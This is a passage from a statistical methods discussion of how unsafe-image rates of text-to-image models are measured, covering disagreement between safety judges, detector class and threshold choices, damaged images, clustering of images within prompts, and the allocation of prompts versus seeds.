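| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 9.2% | 11.0% | 3.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.3% | 22.9% | 11.1% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 9.2% | 12.0% | 5.9% |

The rates in the first column differ by a factor of two, but all four judges rank the three models in the same order. All four also give a higher unsafe rate to a model trained on 5% unsafe images than to one trained on 1.2%. The finding that unsafe training data leads to more unsafe output therefore doesn't depend on which judge's rates are correct.

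The choice of judge affects the measured size of an effect more than its direction. Adding 1.2% unsafe training images raised the rate by 4.0 points when measured with LlavaGuard but by 1.8 with LlamaGuard-3. SafeCLIP reduced the rate by 36% to 58%, depending on the judge. A small difference can also disappear under another judge. With ordinary CLIP as the text encoder and no unsafe training images, LlavaGuard gave a rate of 14.7%, about two points lower than with the default encoder, while the safety checker gave 9.2% for both.

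LlamaGuard-3 gives an unsafe rate of 11.0% for the least safe model in the table, and ShieldGemma gives 11.1% for the safest. A paper that tested the first model with LlamaGuard-3 and a paper that tested the second with ShieldGemma could therefore report that the models were equally safe.

How strict a judge is depends on the prompts. Stable Diffusion's safety checker ties for the lowest rate in the first column, but on the nudity prompts of Ziv and Sharif it flagged more than twice as many images as NudeNet. The most likely reason is that the checker looks mainly for sexual content, while the prompts of Friedrich and colleagues also cover subjects such as weapons, self-harm and animal cruelty.

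### When the ranking survives and when it doesn't

Rearranging the first equation shows why an imperfect judge can still rank models correctly:

observed rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate.

The expected observed rate increases linearly with the true rate if the judge's sensitivity is higher than its false-positive rate. So if the judge has the same two error rates for both models, the model with the higher true rate also has the higher expected observed rate. The difference between the models shrinks, however. With the hypothetical judge above, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.5 points.

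The guarantee fails if the judge has different error rates on different models. Suppose model A has a true rate of 10%, model B has a true rate of 8%, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe images from both. Model B often produces images with red lighting, which the judge sometimes mistakes for blood, so the false-positive rate is 10% for B and 5% for A. The observed rates are then 13.5% for A and 16.4% for B, so B looks less safe even though it is safer. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 10.0% and 13.4%, which widens the gap from 2.9 to 3.4 points because the correction divides it by J.

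Fiedler found such a failure in real data. In a test with biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one language model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before relying on a shared correction, but this requires many of the human labels that a shared correction would otherwise avoid.

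In published image tests too, changing the judge can reverse the order of two defences. Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, compared defences against nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, first with NudeNet and then with GPT-4o mini, a language model that can also read images. The defences included ESD, which retrains the model to avoid a concept, and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. On a set of adversarial prompts called P4D, NudeNet gave rates of 30% for ESD and 41% for Safe Latent Diffusion, while GPT-4o mini gave 28% and 19%. The order also changed on a second adversarial set, Ring-A-Bell, but not on I2P. Nguyen and Patel used the second judge to check their own defence, which had the lowest rate on four of five prompt sets, so their main claim held up despite the changes in order among some other defences.

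In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, changing the judge reverses the order of two image generators. The paper mainly concludes that generators built on language models produce more unsafe images than diffusion models. On 30 long, detailed prompts, the main judge gave an average unsafe share of 0.280 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a diffusion model, and at least 0.300 for each of the five language-model generators. Under the second judge, the share was 0.383 for Stable Diffusion and only 0.313 for Janus, one of the five. The paper describes the two sets of results as consistent, which is true of the overall pattern but not of this pair.

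### Which body parts count, and at what confidence

The same judge can give very different rates depending on how researchers turn its output into a label. NudeNet, for example, detects body parts and gives each detection a class, such as "exposed belly", and a confidence score. Researchers must choose which classes count as nudity and how high the score must be.

Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia as nudity, while *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) counted nine of NudeNet's 16 classes, all exposed body parts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also counted nine classes, including armpits, feet and belly, so a picture of someone in a swimsuit could count as nude.

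*ScaleErasure* (2026) lists the detections on I2P by body part, so they can be recounted under different rules. The table covers three versions of the paper's model: one undefended, one with UCE (a defence that edits the weights directly), and one with the paper's own defence. The totals for the shorter lists of body parts are calculated from the published counts.

| Exposed parts counted | No defence | UCE | ScaleErasure |
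|---|---|---|---|
| All nine classes | 1,042 | 646 | 182 |
| Without armpits, belly and feet | 331 | 358 | 47 |
| Also without buttocks and male breasts | 286 | 326 | 36 |
| Genitalia only | 3 | 22 | 3 |

Armpits make up 485 of the 1,042 detections. UCE appears to reduce nudity by 38% when all nine classes are counted, but to increase it by 8% when armpits, belly and feet are excluded. Most of the detections the defence removed were armpits, while detections of genitalia rose from 3 to 22. These counts can't be converted into unsafe rates because one image can contain several detections, but the choice of classes could also change the direction of an effect on a rate.

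A lower confidence threshold catches more unsafe images (higher sensitivity) but also flags more safe ones (a higher false-positive rate), so the right threshold depends on the purpose. *GEM* (2026) uses NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6 to measure its unsafe rate and 0.2 to censor the pictures it prints, since an unnecessary black bar does little harm. A picture can therefore be censored in the paper but counted as safe in its results.

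Researchers often copy these settings from earlier work to keep their results comparable. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) varies the number of classes (four or six), the threshold (0.45 or 0.6) and the version of NudeNet (one of two) by benchmark. Within each table, the same settings apply to every method, so those comparisons are fair, but rates from different tables aren't comparable.

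Raising the threshold does not remove every false alarm, because the detector sometimes misidentifies what a picture shows. *VisualErase* (2026) tested its defence against an attack that tries to bring nudity back. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, while a stricter check for recognizable anatomy flagged none. NudeNet had reacted to blurred patches, male torsos, armour and puppets, so its unsafe rate of 31% could consist entirely of errors. However, the stricter check was designed to avoid false alarms, so it may miss partial nudity, and it also gives the paper's own defence a perfect score.

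People in the United States rated Q16's training images on a five-point scale from "immoral" to "moral", and Q16 was trained to flag those with an average rating below 2.5. Its labels therefore reflect those raters' moral disapproval, which only partly overlaps with what a developer would call unsafe.

### Damaged images

A model can also get a low unsafe rate by failing to draw what the prompt describes. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* took 50 complicated prompts from the message board 4chan and generated ten images for each. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 80.0% of the images were damaged, showing garbled shapes, black patches or fragments of the prompt as text. The highest share for any language-model generator was 4.5%. Across the models, the judge labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from these prompts as safe.

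When the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones and left the rest of the prompt much the same, 75.5% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were still damaged, so the unsafe words were not the main cause. The prompts were chosen for their complexity, so the 80% figure doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Translating the 30 long prompts into Chinese had a similar effect. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its few-step version produced damaged or unrelated images and had an unsafe rate of zero, while the language-model generators continued to produce unsafe images.

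Calling a garbled image safe is usually correct, so the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts for judge errors, can't help here. The unsafe rate depends on both how often the model manages to draw the scene and how often the scene is unsafe. If 80% of images are damaged and the judge passes nearly all of them, the unsafe rate can't go much above 20%, even if every intact image is unsafe. An observed rate of 10% would then mean that the judge flagged almost half of the intact images.

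Degraded image quality can also raise the measured unsafe rate. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned a model for 20,000 training steps on about 3,100 safe pictures, its images deteriorated into artifacts that the judge flagged as unsafe. They shortened the fine-tuning to 1,000 steps for that comparison.

Their training records show both effects in one model, which was trained for 100,000 steps without any images labelled unsafe. After 12,500 steps, it produced only noise, which the judge never flagged. The judge flagged 33.5% of its images after 25,000 steps, but only 15.6% at the end of training. A model trained with 1.2% unsafe images had almost the same rate at 25,000 steps, 33.7%, so at that stage the judge was probably flagging images more because they were half-formed than because of anything the models had learned from unsafe images.

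Generation settings also affect image quality, so they can change the measured unsafe rate without changing the model's tendency to draw unsafe scenes. A run with too few denoising steps may produce shapes that the judge fails to recognize as a body or mistakes for a wound. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that NudeNet and Q16 often label meaningless noise as safe, so defences that ruin the image get better safety scores. They replaced the yes-or-no label with four: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and not relevant to the prompt. With the last label, a study can report how many images failed and calculate the unsafe rate among the rest.

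## Why images from one prompt are not independent evidence

Generating more images doesn't change the judge's error rate, but it does reduce random scatter in the estimate. How quickly the scatter shrinks depends on how the images are spread across prompts. Suppose two studies each generate 4,096 images, one from 4,096 prompts and the other from 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. If both sets of prompts are random draws from the same large collection, both studies estimate the same unsafe rate, but the first will usually come much closer to it.

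The 16 images from a prompt are not independent evidence because they all share the same p_i, the prompt's unsafe probability. Each seed gives an independent draw only once the prompt is fixed. If the second study happens to include the massacre prompt from the earlier example, that one chance selection adds 16 unsafe images to its count.

### Variation between prompts and between seeds

Pick a prompt at random and generate one image. The variance of its 0-or-1 label, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is q(1 − q), where q is the unsafe rate. It has two parts:

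q(1 − q) = Var(p_i) + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

The first part is the variance between prompts, which is large if some prompts produce unsafe images much more often than others. The second is the variance within prompts, which comes from the seeds. It is largest for prompts with a p_i near 0.5 and zero for prompts whose images always get the same label. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance the same way for language models, into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers.

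The lemon, soldier and massacre prompts had unsafe probabilities of 0, 0.3 and 1, so their mean, q, is 0.433 and the total variance is 0.246. Of that variance, 0.176 is between prompts. The other 0.07 is within prompts and comes entirely from the soldier prompt.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that lies between prompts:

ρ = Var(p_i) / [q(1 − q)].

For the three invented prompts, ρ is 0.176 / 0.246, or about 0.71. It would be 0 if every prompt had the same unsafe probability, and 1 if every prompt always gave the same label. It is also the correlation between the labels of two images from the same prompt. If the first image is unsafe, the chance that the next image from the same prompt is also unsafe is q + ρ(1 − q), which is 84% here. If the first image is safe, the chance that the next is unsafe is q(1 − ρ), or 12%. If the images were independent, both chances would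 be 43%.

### The design effect and the effective sample size

Suppose a study draws N prompts at random and generates K images for each. The variance of its per-image rate is then

[Var(p_i) + average of p_i(1 − p_i) / K] / N.

More seeds reduce only the second term. More prompts reduce both. The same formula can also take this form:

[q(1 − q) / NK] × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that NK independent images would give. The second is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces it to a 1965 book by Kish on surveys, in which researchers often interview several people in the same neighbourhood and neighbours tend to resemble each other. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent images that would give an equally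 precise estimate. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

The table shows the effect for 1,000 prompts with ten images each and an unsafe rate of 20%. The last column gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
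|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 5,263 | ±1.1 points |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 3,077 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1,818 | ±1.8 points |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

If ρ is the correlation between images from the same prompt, K images from one prompt are worth K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent images. With ten images per prompt, even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the effective sample size. Adding seeds can't raise a prompt's effective sample size above 1/ρ, which is two images when ρ is 0.5.

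*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same ceiling for language models that rate one item repeatedly. On the VerifyBench test set, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Running an image judge ten times on the same picture would probably add as little information.

Audits of language models have found smaller but still important correlations between answers to the same prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a ρ of 0.258, which makes the 2,400 answers equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which measured how readily Google's Gemini models flatter their users, had a ρ of 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was still 5.15, so 8,830 responses were equivalent to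 about 1,716 independent ones. The paper notes that its published intervals, which treat the responses as independent, are about 2.3 times too narrow. Both audits pooled answers from several models, so these values don't show how alike repeated answers from a single model would be.

The effective sample size summarises a variance and is not a real count of images. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting it into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which gives an exact interval but assumes a whole number of independent trials. The warning matters most when unsafe images are rare, because the usual approximations are then poor.

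### Calculating the error from the labels

A study that has kept its labels doesn't need to know ρ in advance. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which starts from the ordinary formula and adds a term for every pair of images from the same prompt:

SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 / n²) × sum over pairs of (b_ik − q̂)(b_il − q̂).

Here n is the total number of images, q̂ is the observed rate, and b_ik and b_il are the labels of two different images of prompt i. The sum counts each pair in both orders. A pair adds to the error if its labels match and reduces it if they differ. If the images are independent, these contributions roughly cancel.

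With the same number of images for every prompt, the formula becomes much simpler. It needs only the unsafe share u_i of each prompt:

SE = √[(u_1 − q̂)² + (u_2 − q̂)² + … + (u_N − q̂)²] / N.

In an earlier example, five prompts with ten images each produced 10, 9, 4, 0 and 0 unsafe images, a rate of 46%. Treating the 50 images as independent gives a standard error of 7.0 points. The clustered formula gives 19.1 points, 2.7 times as large. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of 7.3, which implies a within-prompt correlation ρ of about 0.7.

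Miller found similar gaps in real tests of language models. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. In MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as separate questions. A study makes this mistake when it enters N × K images into the ordinary formula.

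The cluster bootstrap estimates the error by simulation. It draws N prompts at random from the study's list, allowing repeats, and keeps all the images from each prompt drawn. It calculates the rate, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws individual images, would treat them as independent and give an interval that is too narrow. The cluster bootstrap also works for measures whose error has no convenient formula, such as the expected maximum inappropriateness.

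A hierarchical bootstrap resamples prompts, then resamples the images within each prompt. It gives wider intervals than resampling prompts alone, because each prompt's share of unsafe images already includes the random variation between seeds, and the second step adds that variation again. The difference is largest when K, the number of images per prompt, is small.

Neither method is reliable with very few prompts. Anglin tested them on simulated texts grouped by person, as images are grouped by prompt. The average probability of a correct label was 0.9, and ρ was about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true value only 91.7% of the time, even with an adjustment for small samples. The hierarchical bootstrap with the same adjustment reached 94.7%, as did a formula that used the effective sample size and allowed for the small number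 of people.

These differences hardly matter for I2P, which has 4,703 prompts. They could matter for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, which compared models on 30 long prompts with ten images each, because those 300 images come from only 30 independently chosen prompts.

### The beta-binomial model

Many papers publish only summary figures, so readers can't calculate a clustered standard error from the labels. They can still estimate ρ if they assume a distribution for the probability of an unsafe image across prompts. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Each prompt's probability, p_i, is drawn from this distribution, and each of its images is unsafe with that probability. The number of unsafe images per prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution.

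The two parameters translate directly into the quantities above:

q = α / (α + β)

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1).

If α and β are both 1, every unsafe probability from 0 to 1 is equally common and ρ is one third. If both are well above 1, most prompts have similar probabilities and ρ is small. If both are below 1, the curve is high at the two ends and low in the middle, so most prompts are almost always safe or almost always unsafe.

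Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this model to predict how often repeated attacks on a language model succeed. Their formula for the chance that K attempts all fail also gives the chance that a prompt has no unsafe images among K:

[β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + K − 1) / (α + β + K − 1)].

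Each factor is the chance that the next image is safe, given that all the earlier ones were. The factors get closer to 1 because a prompt that has produced only safe images so far is more likely to have a low p_i. If the images were independent, every factor would be 1 − q.

A study with per-prompt counts can estimate α and β by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed counts most probable. Feng and colleagues advise against fitting a Beta curve directly to the shares u_i. With few images per prompt, these shares vary more than the true probabilities because they also contain the randomness of the seeds, so the fit would overstate the differences between prompts. In their simulation with 159 prompts, ten attempts per prompt gave much better estimates than five, and 50 were almost as good as 1,000.

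### An experiment with 256 prompts and 16 seeds

*No Safe Dose* includes an experiment on this question. Friedrich and colleagues started with 7.94 million pictures made by FLUX and Midjourney, of which LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 as unsafe. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model design on seven versions of this collection and kept all other training settings the same. Four versions had around eight million pictures, with unsafe shares of 0%, 1.2%, 5% and 9.6%. The other three had 100,000 or a million pictures.

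Each model then generated one image for each of the 10,000 test prompts, at 512 × 512 pixels and 50 steps. The adversarial prompts covered nine kinds of unsafe content. The unsafe rate rose from 16.6% for the model trained without unsafe pictures to 26.4% for the model trained with the largest share of them. The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to a rate of 20.6% in a training set of eight million and 26.2% in a set of one million.

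The 16.6% rate was harder to explain, because a model trained only on pictures that all four of the researchers' judges considered safe still had a rate of 13.6%. One possible explanation was that a fixed group of prompts always fails. To check this, the researchers used the model trained without pictures labelled unsafe to generate 16 images for each of 256 of the test prompts.

The judge flagged none of the 16 images for 57% of the prompts, some of them for 40% and all of them for 2%. The prompts therefore differ greatly in how often they produce unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues concluded that the remaining unsafe output is a matter of probability and doesn't come from a fixed set of failing prompts, which is true in the sense that few prompts fail every time. If the percentages follow the usual rounding rules, the only counts that match them and add up to 256 are 147 prompts that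 were never unsafe, 103 that sometimes were and 6 that always were. Those six made up about 2% of the prompts and produced 15% of the unsafe images.

The overall rate was 15.58%, with a published 95% interval of ±1.11 points. The ordinary formula for 4,096 independent images reproduces this interval exactly:

1.96 × √(0.1558 × 0.8442 / 4,096) = 0.0111.

The same formula was appropriate in the main test, which used one image per prompt. Here it does not account for the 4,096 images coming from only 256 prompts.

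The beta-binomial model estimates the missing correction. The table shows the model's predictions for different values of ρ, with the rate fixed at 15.58%. All figures except those in the last row are calculated from the published rate.

| ρ | Never unsafe | Unsafe for some seeds | Unsafe for all 16 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | ±1.1 points |
| 0.4 | 50.7% | 48.6% | 0.7% | ±2.9 points |
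| 0.5 | 57.8% | 40.6% | 1.6% | ±3.2 points |
| 0.6 | 64.2% | 32.7% | 3.1% | ±3.5 points |
| Published | 57% | 40% | 2% | ±1.11 points |

If all images had been independent and equally likely to be unsafe, only about 17 prompts would have produced no unsafe images, but 147 did. A ρ of 0.5 fits all three shares closely. This gives α = 0.156 and β = 0.844, so most prompts have a very low probability of producing an unsafe image and a few have a very high one. After one unsafe image, the chance that the next image from the same prompt is unsafe rises from 16% to 58%.

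The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the 4,096 images give about as much information as 482 independent ones. If the 256 prompts are a random sample from a wider population, the interval is about 12.3% to 18.8%, compared with the published 14.5% to 16.7%. The same model's rate on all 10,000 test prompts was within both intervals, so it doesn't show which is right.

The published interval is too narrow for a random sample of prompts, whether or not the prompts' unsafe rates follow a Beta distribution. About 638 of the 4,096 images were unsafe, and 96 of them came from the six prompts that always failed. The other 542 came from the 103 prompts with mixed results, an average of 5.3 out of 16. The design effect is smallest, about 5.2, if those 103 prompts all had nearly the same number of unsafe images, and largest, about 13.0, if as many as possible had either one or 15. The corresponding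 intervals are ±2.5 and ±4.0 points.

Friedrich and colleagues used the same 256 prompts and 16 seeds to test whether the text encoder was responsible for the remaining unsafe images. They took the difference between the average encodings of 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, and removed this direction from the encoded prompts before generating images. The rate of unsafe images was 16.82% ± 1.15, compared with 15.43% ± 1.11 when they removed a random direction instead. Both intervals again match the formula for independent images. This doesn't necessarily weaken the conclusion that removing the direction didn't help, because differences between prompts largely cancel when every run uses the same prompts.

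### Which prompts the interval should represent

Whether ±3.2 points is the right interval depends on what the 256 prompts are meant to represent. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that correlation in the data alone does not justify clustered standard errors. If the reason for clustering is how the data were sampled, the population must also contain clusters that the sample missed. For a prompt list, those clusters are other prompts the researchers could have drawn.

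Their simulation shows that the difference can be large. They drew about 100,000 people at random from a population of ten million in 100 groups and estimated the effect of a treatment. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. The ordinary one was correct because the sample included every group, so there were no unseen groups to allow for, and the treatment varied randomly within each group.

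Similarly, a developer may care only about a fixed list of prompts, for example to check whether a software update has changed the results. The choice of prompts is then no longer random, and only the seeds cause variation. The variance is

q(1 − q)(1 − ρ) / NK,

which is smaller than for independent images. In the experiment with 256 prompts, a ρ of 0.5 gives an interval of about ±0.8 points. The published ±1.11 is therefore too wide for these particular prompts and too narrow for prompts in general. It would suit a study with 4,096 different prompts and one image each.

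Most readers probably want a rate that applies beyond the 256 sampled prompts. Even if they care only about the full test list of 10,000, the clustered interval hardly changes, because the sample covers less than 3% of the list. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs, which can also change the rate.

The prompts may also be related to each other. Kaur points out that test prompts often come from a small number of templates, so results can be similar across a family of prompts. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, the design effect is 3.4. I2P has a similar structure because its prompts came from keyword searches. If the goal is to learn about other keywords, the bootstrap should resample keywords, each with all its prompts, and there are only about 25 keywords.

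### Recovering ρ from two published rates

A per-image rate and an any-of-K rate are also enough, together, to estimate ρ. The per-image rate gives q, and the any-of-K rate gives the share of prompts without an unsafe image. That leaves ρ as the only unknown in the beta-binomial formula.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* reports that 24.74% of FLUX.1 Dev's images on I2P were unsafe, and that 53.97% of prompts produced at least one unsafe image in ten. If every prompt had the same probability of producing an unsafe image, the second figure would be about 94%. A beta-binomial model with a within-prompt correlation (ρ) of 0.5 gives 54.1%, which is much closer. With that correlation and ten images per prompt, the variance of the estimated per-image rate is 5.5 times what it would be for independent images (a design effect of 5.5). The 47,030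 images therefore give about as much information as 8,600 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval around 24.74% is roughly ±0.9 points instead of ±0.4.

The same calculation gives a ρ of 0.52 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 0.49 for Qwen-Image and 0.65 for PixArt. Three of these four values are close to the result from *No Safe Dose*, which used a different model, judge and prompt list, though this could be a coincidence. PixArt's higher value shows that ρ can differ between models even on the same prompts.

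These estimates also depend much more on the Beta distribution than the estimate from *No Safe Dose*, where three published shares restricted the possibilities. With only the two rates for FLUX.1 Dev, ρ could be anywhere from about 0.20, if all affected prompts have nearly the same number of unsafe images, to about 0.83, if each has either one or ten.

A single rate is not enough for the calculation. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its language model Claude 2, in which the model gave five responses to each of 328 prompts. The report states that four prompts led to a harmful response, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. It says the model failed in about half of the responses to one of these prompts, which suggests clustering but doesn't give a value for ρ.

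ρ can differ greatly between prompt sets. For the economic-harm requests from MM-SafetyBench, Qwen-Image's rates of 18.2% per image and 79.1% for any-of-10 imply a ρ of about 0.06 and a design effect of 1.5, compared with a design effect of 5.4 for the same model on I2P. ρ may be lower here because the requests resemble each other, or because the judge made occasional random errors on all of them.

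Feng and colleagues also describe their fitted parameters as properties of a particular prompt set and test procedure. A ρ of 0.5 is a reasonable first guess for a mixed prompt list such as I2P, but researchers who have kept their per-prompt counts can calculate their own value.

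## How many prompts and how many seeds per prompt

Researchers with a limited budget must choose between testing more prompts and generating more images per prompt. Testing more prompts is usually better because prompts differ so much in how often they produce unsafe images.

Rearranging the variance formula from the previous section, for N prompts with K images each, gives

variance of the per-image rate = q(1 − q) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / K] / N.

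The table applies this formula to 1,000 prompts with an unsafe rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.5. The last column shows the interval for the same total number of images when each image has its own prompt.

| Images per prompt (K) | ρ + (1 − ρ) / K | Standard error relative to K = 1 | 95% interval | 95% interval with a new prompt for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | ±2.48 points | ±2.48 points |
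| 5 | 0.60 | 77% | ±1.92 points | ±1.11 points |
| 10 | 0.55 | 74% | ±1.84 points | ±0.78 points |
| 50 | 0.51 | 71% | ±1.77 points | ±0.35 points |

Going from one seed per prompt to ten cuts the standard error by about a quarter. Using ten times as many prompts with one seed each requires the same number of images but cuts the standard error by about two thirds. Going from ten seeds per prompt to 50 requires another 40,000 images and narrows the interval by less than 0.1 points.

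*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for language models. One response per prompt gives the smallest variance if the number of responses is fixed and new independent prompts require no extra resources. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, also calls the number of questions the most influential factor. It recommends at least three rewordings of each question to estimate the variance, but advises against repeating the same wording just to reduce noise.

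Extra seeds help more when ρ is low. Miller gives an example in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so ρ is one third. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more can never cut it by more than two thirds. For Qwen-Image on the economic-harm requests, where ρ was only about 0.06, ten seeds per prompt would cut the standard error by about 61%, almost as much as using ten times as many prompts.

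Researchers can also run out of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested ways of allocating an evaluation budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. A strategy that asked each question once stopped improving when it ran out of questions. The paper's own method also added questions first, but then switched to new wordings of the prompt.

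### When prompts cost money

New prompts are not always free, because someone may have to write and check them. Let c₁ be the cost of adding a prompt and c₂ the cost of generating and judging an image. A study then costs N(c₁ + c₂K), and for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

(c₁ + c₂K) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / K].

This is smallest when

K = √[(c₁ / c₂) × (1 − ρ) / ρ].

Aliaga and Ren (2006) use this formula in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* to decide how many women to interview in each area. In eight countries, adding an area cost 10 to 52 times as much as adding an interview, and ρ averaged 0.047. The best number of interviews per area averaged 23. If ρ were 0.5, the best number would be only three to seven at the same cost ratios.

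Images are cheap to generate and judge automatically. Friedrich and colleagues used about 142 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor) to generate a million images and another 44 to label them with four judges. That is about 0.7 seconds per image, or roughly $0.0005 at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. If each prompt costs $0.50 to write and ρ is 0.5, the formula gives a K of about 30.

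If people also check every image at $0.05 each, a prompt costs only about ten times as much as an image, and the best K falls to about three. With a budget of $500 and an unsafe rate of 20%, the options are:

| Images per prompt (K) | Prompts | Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 909 | 909 | ±2.6 points |
| 3 | 769 | 2,307 | ±2.3 points |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | ±2.6 points |
| 50 | 166 | 8,300 | ±4.3 points |

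A rough guess at the costs and ρ is enough to choose the number of images per prompt, because one or ten is only slightly worse than three. Fifty is much worse, even though it produces the most images. The prompts in a published list such as I2P are free, so a study should use every prompt once before adding a second seed.

### How soon new seeds repeat old images

The best K may also differ between models because some produce more varied images than others. In *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated 300 images for each of 50 prompts on three models: Google's Imagen, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. They scored the similarity of image pairs from 0 to 1 and used human ratings to set 0.85 as the threshold for "high" similarity. For each number of seeds, they then calculated the average similarity between the two most similar images.

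Imagen reached the threshold with far fewer seeds than the other two models, though the exact limits vary within the paper. The abstract gives 10–50 seeds for Imagen and 50–200 for the others, while the introduction gives 10–20 and 100–200. The discussion of the plotted results gives 5–10 for Imagen and 50–100 for DALL-E 3.

These limits don't show when new seeds stop being useful for a safety test. Fifty images form 1,225 pairs, so two images may look alike even if most are different. Tang and colleagues also measured appearance, not safety. Two very different pictures of lemons are both safe, while two similar pictures of a soldier may differ in whether a wound is visible.

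If a model's images vary less, those from different seeds will probably get the same label more often, which raises ρ and reduces the benefit of extra seeds. Longer prompts and more concrete words also tended to produce more similar images, so ρ measured on short, vague prompts may be too low for long, detailed ones.

### What published studies chose

Published safety tests have used from one to 16 or more images per prompt. The intervals below are calculated for an unsafe rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.5, as if each list were a random sample of prompts. They are meant for comparing the designs, not as margins of error for the published results.

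| Test | Prompts (N) | Images per prompt (K) | Total images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, nudity | 4,703 | 1 | 4,703 | ±1.1 points |
| Friedrich and colleagues, main test | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.8 points |
| Ziv and Sharif, nudity | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | ±1.9 points |
| *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, I2P | 4,703 | 10 | 47,030 | ±0.8 points |
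| Friedrich and colleagues, repeated seeds | 256 | 16 | 4,096 | ±3.6 points |

Generating one image for each of 10,000 prompts gives about the same precision as generating ten for each of 4,703, with about a fifth of the images. But researchers who generated more images per prompt had questions that one image per prompt can't answer. Ziv and Sharif wanted to know what happens when a user retries a prompt, and Friedrich and colleagues used 16 seeds to find out whether the same prompts always fail.

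Friedrich and colleagues also generated the 10,000 images five times, with a different seed setting for each run, on each of five separately trained versions of the model whose training images were 1.2% unsafe. If each image had its own independent noise, the rates for one version should have a standard deviation of at most about 0.4 points between runs, but the published standard deviations are 0.5 to 0.8 points. In three of the five versions, seed 314 gave the highest rate and seed 1331 the lowest, about two points apart.

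One possible explanation is that many prompts in a run shared the same starting noise, so an unusual seed affected them all. However, the published table is weak evidence because its first row and first column are identical, which suggests a copying error.

### A fixed list or the prompts it stands for

The value of extra seeds also depends on whether the goal is to estimate the rate on a particular list of prompts or on the wider population of prompts that the list represents. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compares a fixed list to a driving theory test with published questions, where learners only need to know those questions. Wang argues that in most tests of language models, the questions represent a broader ability, so the choice of questions adds uncertainty too.

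The difference is large for FLUX.1 Dev on I2P. These intervals are calculated from its published rate of 24.74% and a ρ of 0.5, using all 4,703 prompts:

| Images per prompt (K) | Rate on these prompts | Rate on the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.87 points | ±1.23 points |
| 5 | ±0.39 points | ±0.96 points |
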